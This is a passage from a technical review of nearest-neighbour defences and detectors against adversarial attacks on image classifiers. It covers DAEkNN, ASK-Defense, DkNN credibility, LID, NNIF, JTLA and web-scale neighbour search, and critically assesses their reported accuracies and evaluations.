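Here $p_a^l(c)$ is the share of class *c* among the attacked neighbours in layer *l* and $p_b^l(c)$ its share among the clean, or benign, ones. The weights depend on how far away the two groups are. If $d_a$ is the distance to the attacked neighbours and $d_b$ the distance to the clean ones, then

$$\omega_a=\frac{e^{d_b}}{e^{d_a}+e^{d_b}},\qquad \omega_b=1-\omega_a$$

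and the closer group counts for more.

An attacked picture of a cat might have four dogs and one cat among its five nearest clean examples, so a plain vote returns "dog". Its five nearest attacked examples might all be cats. If the clean group is at a distance of 5 and the attacked group at 4, the attacked group has a weight of 0.73 and the clean group 0.27. The cat then scores 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.78 and the dog scores 0.22, so the weighted vote correctly returns "cat".

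The weights are sensitive to the scale of the distances in a layer. If every distance in the example were ten times as large, the attacked group would have a weight above 0.9999 and the clean neighbours would hardly matter. DAEkNN can therefore combine both groups in one layer and rely almost entirely on one of them in another.

The next table combines the main CIFAR-10 results with an ablation in which Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The votes use the third and fourth blocks of VGG16, and the attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

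| Network | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Network's output | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| | Vote among clean examples | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| | Vote with attacked examples added | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Adversarially trained | Network's output | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| | Vote among clean examples | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| | Vote with attacked examples added (DAEkNN) | 78.44% | 50.48% |

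Adversarial training makes by far the largest difference. It raises the ordinary vote's accuracy from 0.06% to 46.66%, and the attacked examples then add less than 4 points. On the ordinary network, the attacked examples add 13 points, but accuracy is still poor. Wang and colleagues had to make the examples for that network with a much weaker attack (a budget of 2), because an ordinary network's representations of strongly attacked images no longer carry useful information about the true class.

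DAEkNN's adversarial accuracy was almost 19 points higher than the adversarially trained network's, and its standard accuracy was 7 points lower. The changes were smaller on MNIST, where adversarial accuracy rose from 62.28% to 68.26% and standard accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.9%.

However, the comparison is uneven. PGD attacked the network's output in every row, so DAEkNN was tested only against a transferred attack, which may account for some of the 19 points.

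*ASK* provides a rough check because Wang and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 4. That network's output scored 31.65% under PGD, almost the same as the network underlying DAEkNN. A plain vote in the same two blocks, also with Euclidean distance, scored 39.26% under their direct ASK-Attack. If the two networks are alike, the vote's lead over the output is about 8 points rather than the 15 in the table. The match is imperfect because the *ASK* experiments searched only 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and may have used a different number of neighbours.

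No one seems to have published a direct attack on DAEkNN. An attacker could use the same smooth scores as ASK-Attack for both groups of neighbours, and the weights already have a gradient. The stored attacked examples might help the attacker, because a cat that PGD has pushed towards the dogs still counts as a cat, so a dog may not have to move as far to be labelled "cat". This would also explain why standard accuracy falls a little when the attacked examples are added.

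The baseline is also weak because its network was trained with a budget of 4 but attacked with a budget of 8. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 given standard adversarial training at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Its accuracy was 82.78% on ordinary images, 51.30% under 20-step PGD and 47.63% under the stronger AutoAttack. It is a different network, but without using neighbours it matched DAEkNN under PGD and was about 4 points more accurate on ordinary images. Training at the attack's budget may therefore improve robustness as much as adding a neighbour search.

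### Training against attacks on the neighbours

Adversarial training normally protects the output, and the hidden layers benefit only indirectly. ASK-Defense trains one of the hidden layers to resist attacks on its neighbours as well. For each training image, Wang and colleagues compute two adversarial versions, one against the network's output and one against the similarities in a chosen layer *l*. The network then minimises

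$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L_{\mathrm{ce}}(x^{\mathrm{adv1}},y)+\lambda\,L^l_{\mathrm{ask}}(x^{\mathrm{adv2}},y)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the first version. The second is the loss from ASK-Attack on the second version. The constant λ balances the two, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary adversarial training. The experiments used λ = 1.

The defence scores each class a little differently from the attack. The attack takes the exponential of the average similarity, whereas the defence adds up the exponentials of the individual similarities:

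$$S_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(x',z_{c,k})}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose τ = 0.1, as in the experiments, and each class has two reference examples. The right class has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the wrong class has 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are equal, so the attack's formula would give each class half of the total score. The defence's formula gives the right class 91%, because one very similar example outweighs a dissimilar one. This suits training, where some of the reference examples will look nothing like the image. Wang and colleagues take them from a batch with a fixed number from each class, because a full neighbour search at every step would be slow.

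The ASK-Defense loss closely resembles the soft nearest neighbour loss, which also compares an image's similarity to its own class with its similarity to all classes. It differs mainly in being applied to attacked images. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested adversarial training with an added soft nearest neighbour loss. The table shows accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255. ASK-Attack, with *K* = 5 and cosine similarity, targeted the neighbour votes, and PGD targeted the network's outputs.

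| Dataset | Classifier | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | ASK-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Third block votes | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| | Fourth block votes | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| | Both vote | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| | Network's output | 31.65% | 30.9% | 40.36% |
| Imagenette | Third block votes | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| | Fourth block votes | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
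| | Both vote | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| | Network's output | 19.6% | 23.1% | 29.9% |

Unlike the results for DAEkNN, these come from direct attacks. ASK-Defense did best in every row, but the gains for the two-block votes were only about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on Imagenette. In the fourth block, the simpler soft nearest neighbour loss did nearly as well, trailing by only 0.3 points on Imagenette.

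Although the loss was designed to protect the neighbours, it helped the network's own output, which does not use them, more than it helped the two-block vote. The output gained almost 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Imagenette, and the vote's lead over it shrank from about 9 points to 6 on CIFAR-10 and from 15 to 6 on Imagenette.

The choice of block for the loss also matters. A loss on the fourth block protected the third as well, but a loss on the third did not protect the fourth. This is probably because the fourth block's representation is computed from the third's, so training the fourth adjusts the weights of both. A loss on the third does not constrain the later weights, which can amplify any remaining perturbation.

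ASK-Defense can also build on TRADES. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the two-block vote from 33.08% to 40.05% at a perturbation size of 8/255, but only from 65.26% to 67.79% at 4/255.

The attack in the test maximises almost the same loss that the network was trained to resist, so the defence might be good at stopping only this attack. Wang and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 100, and the fourth block's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, to 42.87%. This rules out the possibility that the attack stopped too early, but not that it searched in the wrong directions.

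They also tried the two older attacks, and the results mostly show how much the choice of attack matters. ASK-Defense raised the two-block vote's accuracy from 54.85% to 72% under the 2019 sigmoid attack, a gain of 17 points, compared with 5 points under ASK-Attack. For the network trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss, AdvKNN reduced the fourth block's accuracy to 41.15%, slightly lower than the 41.7% under ASK-Attack.

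No one seems to have independently tested DAEkNN or ASK-Defense since they were published. Such a test matters because the 2020 re-test reversed the conclusion about readouts on adversarially trained MNIST networks.

### Neighbours in training methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses neighbours during training, but usually to improve a network that labels images by its own output. The method that Singh and colleagues propose finds, for each attacked image in a batch, the nearest image of another class according to the network's class scores. It then changes the attacked image's scores *z*, using the scores *z*\* of that neighbour, before computing the loss:

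$$\tilde z=z-\lambda\,\frac{\langle z,z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the part of *z* that points towards the wrong-class neighbour, so that the network has to separate the two by other means. But the printed formula subtracts a multiple of *z* itself, not of *z*\*, so it only makes all the scores slightly smaller without changing their order. With λ = 0.001, the value Singh and colleagues use, and a neighbour with similar scores, the scores shrink by about 0.1%.

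The measured gains are correspondingly small. Combined with MART, a variant of adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified images, the method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.02% to 54.82%. Under AutoAttack it raised accuracy from 47.49% to 49.14%, while the best competing method reached 50.50%. On CIFAR-100, the combination had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, at 26.31%. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 hardly changed when Singh and colleagues varied λ a thousandfold, which makes it doubtful that the projection explains the improvement. They did not test a neighbour vote on the resulting networks.

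Singh and colleagues also include a picture of an adversarially trained MNIST network in which the nearest wrong-class neighbours of each digit come almost entirely from one other class. For example, the neighbours of a 5 are mostly 8s. They take this as a sign that the classes overlap, but they searched only among images of other classes. The picture therefore shows which digits a 5 is most easily confused with, but not whether the 8s lie closer to it than other 5s do.

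*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) uses neighbours to create small artificial training sets that stand in for large ones. Its loss keeps images with small margins close to their attacked copies and pushes them away from the nearest images of other classes. Earlier methods for making such sets only matched the average representation of each class before and after an attack. That average can stay the same even when the attack moves individual images across the class boundary, so pushing images away from their nearest neighbours in other classes follows the margin argument more directly.

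Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*) stay closest to the original idea of classifying by distance in a hidden layer. Their classifier compares an input with a small set of learned prototypes for each class instead of the whole training set. They prove that if the prototype classifier withstands changes of size ε in the layer, the whole system withstands changes of size ε/*L* to the input, where *L* is again the limit on how much the network stretches distances. This guarantee is much like the one for a single neighbour.

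Khan and colleagues limit *L* by adding Gaussian noise to the training images and penalising the network whenever the noise moves a representation too far. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, because it doesn't involve searching for a perturbation. On MNIST, the combined system kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, while the versions with unconstrained networks lost nearly all their accuracy. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee the limit. Random noise seldom points in the direction that a network stretches most. The accuracy is also well below the 89% that Mądry and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained MNIST network at a larger budget.

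An alternative is to leave the network unchanged and repair its representations. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) does this for a system that detects defects in images by measuring the distance from each patch to its nearest stored normal patches. A small additional network, trained on clean and attacked examples, moves attacked representations back towards clean ones before the search. The evaluation included attacks aimed directly at the neighbour distances and attacks that accounted for the repair step. The study reports an improvement of about 27% in a standard measure of detection under attack, and a loss of less than 3% on clean images. These results suggest that such a repair can protect distances to neighbours, but the system has no classes, so whether it would also protect a vote between classes remains untested here.

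## Can disagreement among neighbours reveal an attack?

Disagreement among neighbours exposes many attacked images, but ordinary images sometimes have mixed neighbours too, and an attacker can make the neighbours agree. In a 2019 test that attacked DkNN directly, a threshold on its credibility score caught 57% to 72% of adversarial MNIST digits but also rejected roughly 8% of unaltered ones. Later detectors make better use of the neighbours, though most of their tests against attackers who knew about the detector were weak.

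### Rejecting an input instead of labelling it

A classifier can respond to an attacked input by recovering the right label, which adversarial accuracy measures, or by refusing to answer and passing the input to a person. Refusing is easier because the classifier only has to detect that something is wrong. Suppose an attacked image of a 6 has 150 neighbours labelled 5, 140 labelled 6 and 10 with other labels. DkNN misclassifies the image as a 5, but a detector could still reject it because such a split would be very unusual for a real 5.

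Evaluating a detector requires at least three measurements: the share of attacked inputs it rejects, the share of clean inputs it wrongly rejects, and the accuracy on the inputs it accepts. A detector that rejects every input catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Credibility on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel first tested credibility on non-adversarial images that were unlike the training data. They gave the MNIST network letters from NotMNIST, a set of characters in computer fonts, and gave the SVHN network photographs from CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees.

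| Network | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, as it should be for images that the training data don't support. But the two scores also differ on ordinary images, where softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8 and credibility varies much more. In Sitawarin and Wagner's version of DkNN, unaltered MNIST digits had a mean credibility of 66%. Both scores therefore fall a long way on unfamiliar images, and the averages don't show which score better separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, because that depends on how much the scores of the two groups overlap.

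High credibility also helped to find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where DkNN assigned high credibility to a label that differed from the official one, and found several that were mislabelled, including an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9 and an SVHN 5 labelled as a 1.

DkNN gave most attacked traffic signs from GTSRB a credibility below 0.5, whereas the softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. When DkNN gave an attacked sign high credibility, it had often recovered the true label. However, all three attacks in this experiment targeted the network's output and were not designed to make the neighbours support the wrong class.

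A credibility score below 0.5 is also weaker evidence of an attack than it may seem. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, so it can't be lower than the p-value of the true label. By the conformal guarantee, a threshold of 0.1 should reject no more than about a tenth of unaltered images, but a threshold of 0.5 could reject up to half of them. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so experiments are needed to measure how many attacks a threshold catches.

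### A threshold under direct attack

Sitawarin and Wagner tried a threshold of 0.1 on MNIST images from their 2019 sigmoid attack. The threshold reduced standard accuracy from 98.83% to 91.15%, but 28% of adversarial examples still passed at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, and 43% at a budget of 0.3.

The practical effect can be estimated for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked digits, but the published figures are ambiguous, so the calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that the 91.15% counts rejected clean images as errors. This is very likely, because removing the least credible images should raise accuracy on the rest. The second is that the 28% and 43% refer only to attacked images that changed DkNN's label.

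| | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images kept and labelled correctly | 912 | 912 |
| Clean images rejected | 77–88 | 77–88 |
| Attacked images that change the label | 826 | 1,000 |
| Of these, rejected | 595 | 570 |
| Of these, kept with a wrong label | 231 | 430 |
| Accuracy on all 2,000 images with no threshold | 58% | 49% |
| Accuracy on the images kept | 79–82% | 67–68% |

The results are ranges because two counts are unknown. One is how many of the 12 clean images that DkNN already mislabelled fall below the threshold. The other is how many of the 174 attacked images that DkNN still labels correctly at a budget of 0.2 fall below it. If the 28% is instead a share of all 1,000 attacked images, 280 pass at that budget, and between 106 and 280 of them have a wrong label.

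The threshold clearly helps in this mixture, but attacks rarely make up half of all inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs came from an attacker with a budget of 0.3, the detector would reject 57 of them along with about 760 to 880 clean images, or 13 to 15 false alarms for each attack it caught.

The sigmoid attack was also not designed to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner penalised any ℓ2 change, successful examples had a mean credibility of 5%. When they allowed changes of up to about 3.48, the mean rose to 38%. A larger allowance lets the attack add more neighbours of the wrong class after the label has changed, and each one raises the credibility of the wrong label. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that more guide examples, more steps or a smaller distance threshold could raise credibility further.

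They still consider credibility a more robust signal than the softmax. They expect a threshold to be less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more unaltered images have low credibility. At a threshold of 0.1, these datasets can't do much worse than MNIST, because the conformal guarantee lets at most one unaltered image in ten fall below the threshold and MNIST is already close to that limit. At higher thresholds the difference between datasets could be much larger.

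### Local intrinsic dimension as a warning sign

Credibility uses only the neighbours' labels. Two months before DkNN appeared, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector that uses only their distances. It estimates the local intrinsic dimension (LID) around an input as

$$\text{estimated LID}=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(r_k/r_i)}$$

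where $r_i$ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because the number of neighbours grows much faster with distance.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). An attacker can change every pixel independently, which pushes the image off the surface where the data lie. The image's neighbours then tend to lie on the surfaces of several classes, which together span more directions than any one surface does.

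The detector computes an estimate at every step of the network, including pooling and the softmax, and feeds the estimates to a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. To save time, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of 100 training images instead of the whole training set. In the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the estimates became informative only in the fully connected layers and were most informative at the softmax. This fits poorly with the intuition behind DkNN, which relies on early layers to reveal the attack, though the neighbours' labels might show something there that their distances miss.

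Ma and colleagues report their detector's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN. Against one-step gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, it was only 82.38%.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and added an LID term, computed at the layer just before the softmax, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. This attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, when the detector used that layer alone, and on every image when the detector used all layers.

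Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, did better with a much simpler attack. They ignored the detector and only raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, which makes the network prefer the wrong class by a wider margin. This worked even though they trained each detector on the same attack at the same setting.

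| Confidence setting κ | MNIST: AUC | MNIST: detected | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.19% | 58.56% | 99.05% | 89.17% |
| 20 | 78.61% | 36.79% | 83.24% | 43.18% |
| 40 | 81.94% | 48.89% | 82.87% | 40.38% |

At κ = 40 on CIFAR-10, the detector missed about 60% of attacked images, despite an AUC of nearly 83%. Training on a mixture of confidence settings gave worse results, with detection rates below 45% throughout. Lu and colleagues also made adversarial MNIST examples on a different network, using an attack that penalises the sum of the pixel changes. At κ = 40, about 68% of these were both undetected and misclassified.

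The LID-aware attack was less successful than an ordinary attack with one setting changed, so its failure is weak evidence of the detector's robustness, as is the failure of the guide-image attack on DkNN. According to Lu and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues had already bypassed the LID detector with high-confidence examples in 2018.

### Checking the neighbours against influential examples

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, look for a different kind of disagreement. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training example counted slightly more during training:

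$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The training examples that lower the loss most are the most helpful ones for the network's prediction. For an ordinary image, these tend to be among its nearest neighbours. For an attacked image, they are often much farther away.

Cohen and colleagues' detector, NNIF, records the distances and neighbour ranks of the most helpful and most harmful examples, and trains a logistic regression on them. It can use all layers or only the last hidden layer. For comparison, they built a detector from DkNN's p-values, which Papernot and McDaniel had not done. The DkNN detector worked very poorly with all layers, so they used only the last hidden layer. They also tested the LID detector and one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures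 how far a representation lies from each class's average relative to the spread of the data. The table gives AUC for ResNet-34 networks.

| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 96.88% | 97.82% | 96.48% | 99.5% |
| | PGD | 86.83% | 93.24% | 94.74% | 98.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 93.77% | 67.83% | 74.43% | 96.51% |
| | PGD | 73.78% | 73.71% | 78.53% | 96.60% |
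| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 95.15% | 95.82% | 99.18% | 99.59% |
| | PGD | 79.07% | 80.12% | 94.47% | 96.18% |

DkNN's scores are 10 to 20 points lower under PGD than under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In 2018, its accuracy was also lower under PGD. Both differences probably arise because PGD keeps altering the input after the label changes, which moves it among neighbours that agree on the wrong class.

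NNIF gets nearly all its ability to detect attacks from one measurement, the distance to the most helpful examples. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, this distance alone gave an AUC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four kinds of measurement together. Calculating influence over the whole training set took so long that Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they tested the detector.

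Cohen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knew the scheme and the training data but not the detector's parameters. This attacker added a term to the Carlini-Wagner objective to keep the image's last hidden representation close to those of the training examples most helpful for the original image. On CIFAR-10, NNIF's detection accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and DkNN's from 93.45% to 90.99%. They conclude that NNIF is robust to an informed attacker.

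The attack seems to target the wrong examples, though. Once the label changes, the detector looks at the examples that help the new, wrong label. Staying close to those that helped the old label doesn't hide the mismatch, and it makes the label harder to change. Cohen and colleagues wanted to include the attacked image's own neighbours but considered it infeasible to differentiate through a neighbour search. In the same year, Sitawarin and Wagner presented a smooth approximation designed to avoid that problem.

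### Learning what disagreement is normal

DkNN treats a contradicting neighbour in the first layer exactly like one in the last, although mixed neighbours are much more common in early layers. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, correct for this. Their detector, JTLA, learns how the neighbours' labels are usually distributed in each layer for each class. If $k_i$ of an input's *k* neighbours have label *i* and the usual share is $\pi_i$, the deviation in that layer is

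$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Suppose the network labels an image "dog", but four of its ten neighbours are dogs and six are cats. *T* is 7.5 in a late layer where dogs usually have 90% dog neighbours, but only 0.2 in an early layer where the usual split is even. DkNN would count six contradictions in both layers.

JTLA can use the input and every layer, and optionally pairs of layers, to catch combinations that are odd even when each layer looks normal. It turns each deviation into a p-value and combines these into one value, *q*, for each class. The score for a suspected attack is

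$$\log\frac{\max_{c\neq\hat c}q_c}{q_{\hat c}}$$

where ĉ is the network's label. The score is high when the neighbours are unusual for the predicted class but typical of some other class, as one would expect if an attacker had started from an image of that other class. Unlike the LID and NNIF detectors, JTLA needs no attacked images for training, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attack will come.

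Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used two measures: average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks attacked inputs above clean ones, and the part of the AUC with false alarm rates below 20%, which leaves out thresholds that reject too many clean images to be useful. JTLA did better than DkNN, LID and three other detectors in almost every comparison. DkNN did well under some attacks and badly under others, and LID did poorly in nearly every test.

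The comparison included an attack that targeted the neighbours. The attacker knew the whole network but perhaps not the detector's threshold or chosen layers. Instead of letting only the nearest training examples vote, the attack gave each training example a smooth weight, then reduced the correct class's share of the votes relative to that of the network's second choice. JTLA performed well, though on SVHN a detector that doesn't use neighbours had higher average precision.

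However, this attack targets the total vote across layers, while JTLA uses the distribution of votes within each layer. An attacked image can receive the most votes for its new label and still have many first-layer neighbours that are unusual for that label. A full test would include the deviations and p-values in the attacker's objective. The 2025 system for finding defects with nearest neighbours had a more complete test of this kind, but that system detects damaged objects, not attacked images.

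Raghuram and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images, using a harder test than the letters and rotated digits of 2018. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and showed it CIFAR-100 images of objects outside its ten classes. JTLA again did better than DkNN, both on this test and on the easier pairs of datasets. The Mahalanobis detector did better still, but it was trained on examples of unfamiliar images, which someone deploying a detector may not have.

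## Does the method carry over to large datasets and recent networks?

Nearest-neighbour voting works on large photograph collections, but it is less accurate than the networks whose hidden layers it uses. No one has shown that it withstands a strong direct attack at that scale. In 2019, searching a billion web images for neighbours raised accuracy under transferred attacks from about 4% to 46%, but gave only limited protection when the attacker had the same images. For recent image encoders, the closest evidence comes from image retrieval, which a small perturbation almost completely disables.

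### A billion images as the training set

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) assumed that a perturbation pushes an image off the surface where natural images lie. Their system looks up the 50 nearest natural images and classifies those instead of the input.

Most web images have no class label, so the system runs a ResNet-50 network on every stored image in advance and saves the softmax output. To classify a new image, it averages the saved outputs of the 50 nearest neighbours. An attacker can change which stored outputs the search selects, but not the outputs themselves.

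Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the classes, and the network spreads its output for them over many labels. The most successful weighting reduces their influence:

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3$$

where $\hat s_1$ is the neighbour's highest class probability, $\hat s_2$ the next highest, and so on. If the top class has 0.9 and each of the next 20 has 0.005, the weight is 14.3. If the top class has 0.3 and the next 20 have 0.035 each, it is 0.37.

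The search uses Euclidean distance in one layer at a time. Before the search, average pooling merges nearby positions in the layer, and principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 256 directions in which the images vary most.

The test images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. PGD took ten steps, and the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation was 6% of the image's norm. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, pixels typically change by 0.03, or about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker targeted either the same ResNet-50 or a smaller ResNet-18 without knowing about the search, so both were transfer attacks.

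| Images searched | Standard accuracy | Attack on ResNet-50 | Attack on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare ResNet-50) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr images, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Social media images with relevant hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Random social media images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

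On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a neighbour vote lowered standard accuracy only slightly. Here the reduction was 29 points with the ImageNet training set and 8 with the billion images. Dubey and colleagues found that each doubling of the database raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of points. The billion images amount to about 9.6 doublings of the ImageNet set, and accuracy under the first attack is 17.6 points higher with them, or 1.8 per doubling, although the two sets also contain different kinds of images.

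The 50 billion images did worse than the 1 billion, probably because nobody had selected them for relevance and because the system compressed their representations further. At equal size, images with relevant hashtags gave 1 to 4 points more than random ones. The weighting mattered only for web images. It raised accuracy under the first attack from 41.5% to 46.2% with the 1 billion images, but only from 28.5% to 28.6% with ImageNet, where every image belongs to a class.

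Combining the network's predictions for several crops of the input requires no database and far fewer resources. This defence came close to the nearest-neighbour defence under the first attack, reaching 45.6%, but fell behind it under the second, at 51.2%.

As on small datasets, later layers gave higher standard accuracy, while earlier layers lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew. Wang and colleagues later measured similar layer curves on CIFAR-10. Both results have the same weakness, because the attacks targeted the network's output. A layer that loses less accuracy can also still be less accurate under attack. For example, a layer that falls from 40% to 30% is a worse choice than one that falls from 68% to 46%. Dubey and colleagues used the deepest of their four layers for the main experiments.

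### When the attacker has the database

Dubey and colleagues then gave the attacker the network and the billion images. One of their attacks changes the input *x* to increase

$$\sum_{x'}\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2^2$$

where *g* is the representation used for the search and the sum covers the input's 50 nearest neighbours. This pushes the input away from the images that would have voted for the right class. They concluded that the search gave only limited robustness against such attacks.

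The defence worked better when the attacker had a smaller database or different images. When the defender and attacker each had 500 million images, accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the two sets grew. Dubey and colleagues accept that a defence based on secrecy is insecure against a fully informed attacker, but argue that few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. Their argument is more plausible for a private web collection than for MNIST, which anyone can download.

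These attacks took only ten steps, so they may have understated the problem. Sitawarin and Wagner tried their stronger 2020 attack on a version of the scheme for MNIST. Unlike the original, this version joined the outputs of three convolutional layers into one vector, used PCA to reduce it to 64 numbers, and gave all 50 neighbours equal weight. Its standard accuracy was 98.38%, but it was slightly easier to fool than the network alone.

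Sitawarin and Wagner caution that this doesn't prove the scheme fails on ImageNet. One can't tell from a search among 60,000 digits what a billion images would add, and no one seems to have run the 2020 attack at the original scale.

### A better network instead of more images

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, got similar accuracy from the ImageNet training set alone by changing how the network learns. Their adversarially trained network outputs both a class prediction and a vector of 128 numbers for the neighbour search. During training, a loss pulls the vector of an attacked image towards the vector that a separate, frozen network gives the clean original, and away from the vectors of other images.

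To label an input, the system finds the 50 closest training images and weights their votes by similarity. Under the 2019 ℓ2 attack, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 35.3% accuracy and a ResNet-152 reached 45.6%, almost the same as the ResNet-50 with a billion images. Wu and colleagues compare the 35.3% with 23.5% for the earlier method on the same images, but Dubey and colleagues had reported 28.6%, so the improvement is between 7 and 12 points.

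Their other results are less favourable to the vote. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-152 networks under PGD. The longest attack ran for 500 steps against the votes and 1,000 against the class output.

| Training | Classifier | 10 steps | 30 steps | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | Class output | 0.66% | – | – |
| | Neighbour vote | 15.08% | 11.35% | 10.71% |
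| THAT | Class output | 54.69% | 45.67% | 44.22% |
| | Neighbour vote | 35.38% | 29.24% | 27.67% |

The vote did better than the class output without adversarial training but 16 to 19 points worse with it, assuming that both tests used the same budget, which seems likely. This gap is more striking because PGD targeted the class output, and the vote was tested only on a transferred attack. Votes on adversarially trained networks had beaten the class output on CIFAR-10, but that advantage may not extend to datasets with many classes.

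### Storage and search

For a million training images with 4,096 numbers each, at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, the stored vectors take up

$$10^6\times 4096\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 16.4\ \text{GB}$$

for each layer. Many convolutional layers are much larger. The next table works out the storage for a million images from the sizes that Dubey and colleagues give for the four ResNet-50 layers they searched.

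| Layer | Numbers per image | Uncompressed | After pooling | After PCA to 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of second stage | 802,816 | 3.2 TB | 50 GB | 1 GB |
| End of third stage | 401,408 | 1.6 TB | 100 GB | 1 GB |
| End of fourth stage | 200,704 | 0.8 TB | 66 GB | 1 GB |
| Start of fifth stage | 100,352 | 0.4 TB | 8 GB | 1 GB |

The original DkNN would store all four layers uncompressed, which would take about 6 TB. Compression needn't reduce accuracy, and Dubey and colleagues found that pooling increased it. At 256 numbers per image, a billion images take about 1 TB and 50 billion take 51 TB, so Dubey and colleagues also stored the numbers at very low precision for their largest database. At one bit per number, 50 billion images would fit in 1.6 TB.

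Shorter vectors also save time. An exact search of a million vectors takes about 4.1 billion multiplications if each vector has 4,096 numbers, but only 0.26 billion if each has 256. Approximate search saves time by skipping most of the stored vectors. If the system sorts a million vectors into 1,000 equal groups, compares the input with each group's centre and then searches the ten closest groups, it computes 11,000 distances instead of a million, but it still has to store every vector. With methods of this general kind, a search among billions of images takes milliseconds. After the network is retrained, every stored vector has to be computed again.

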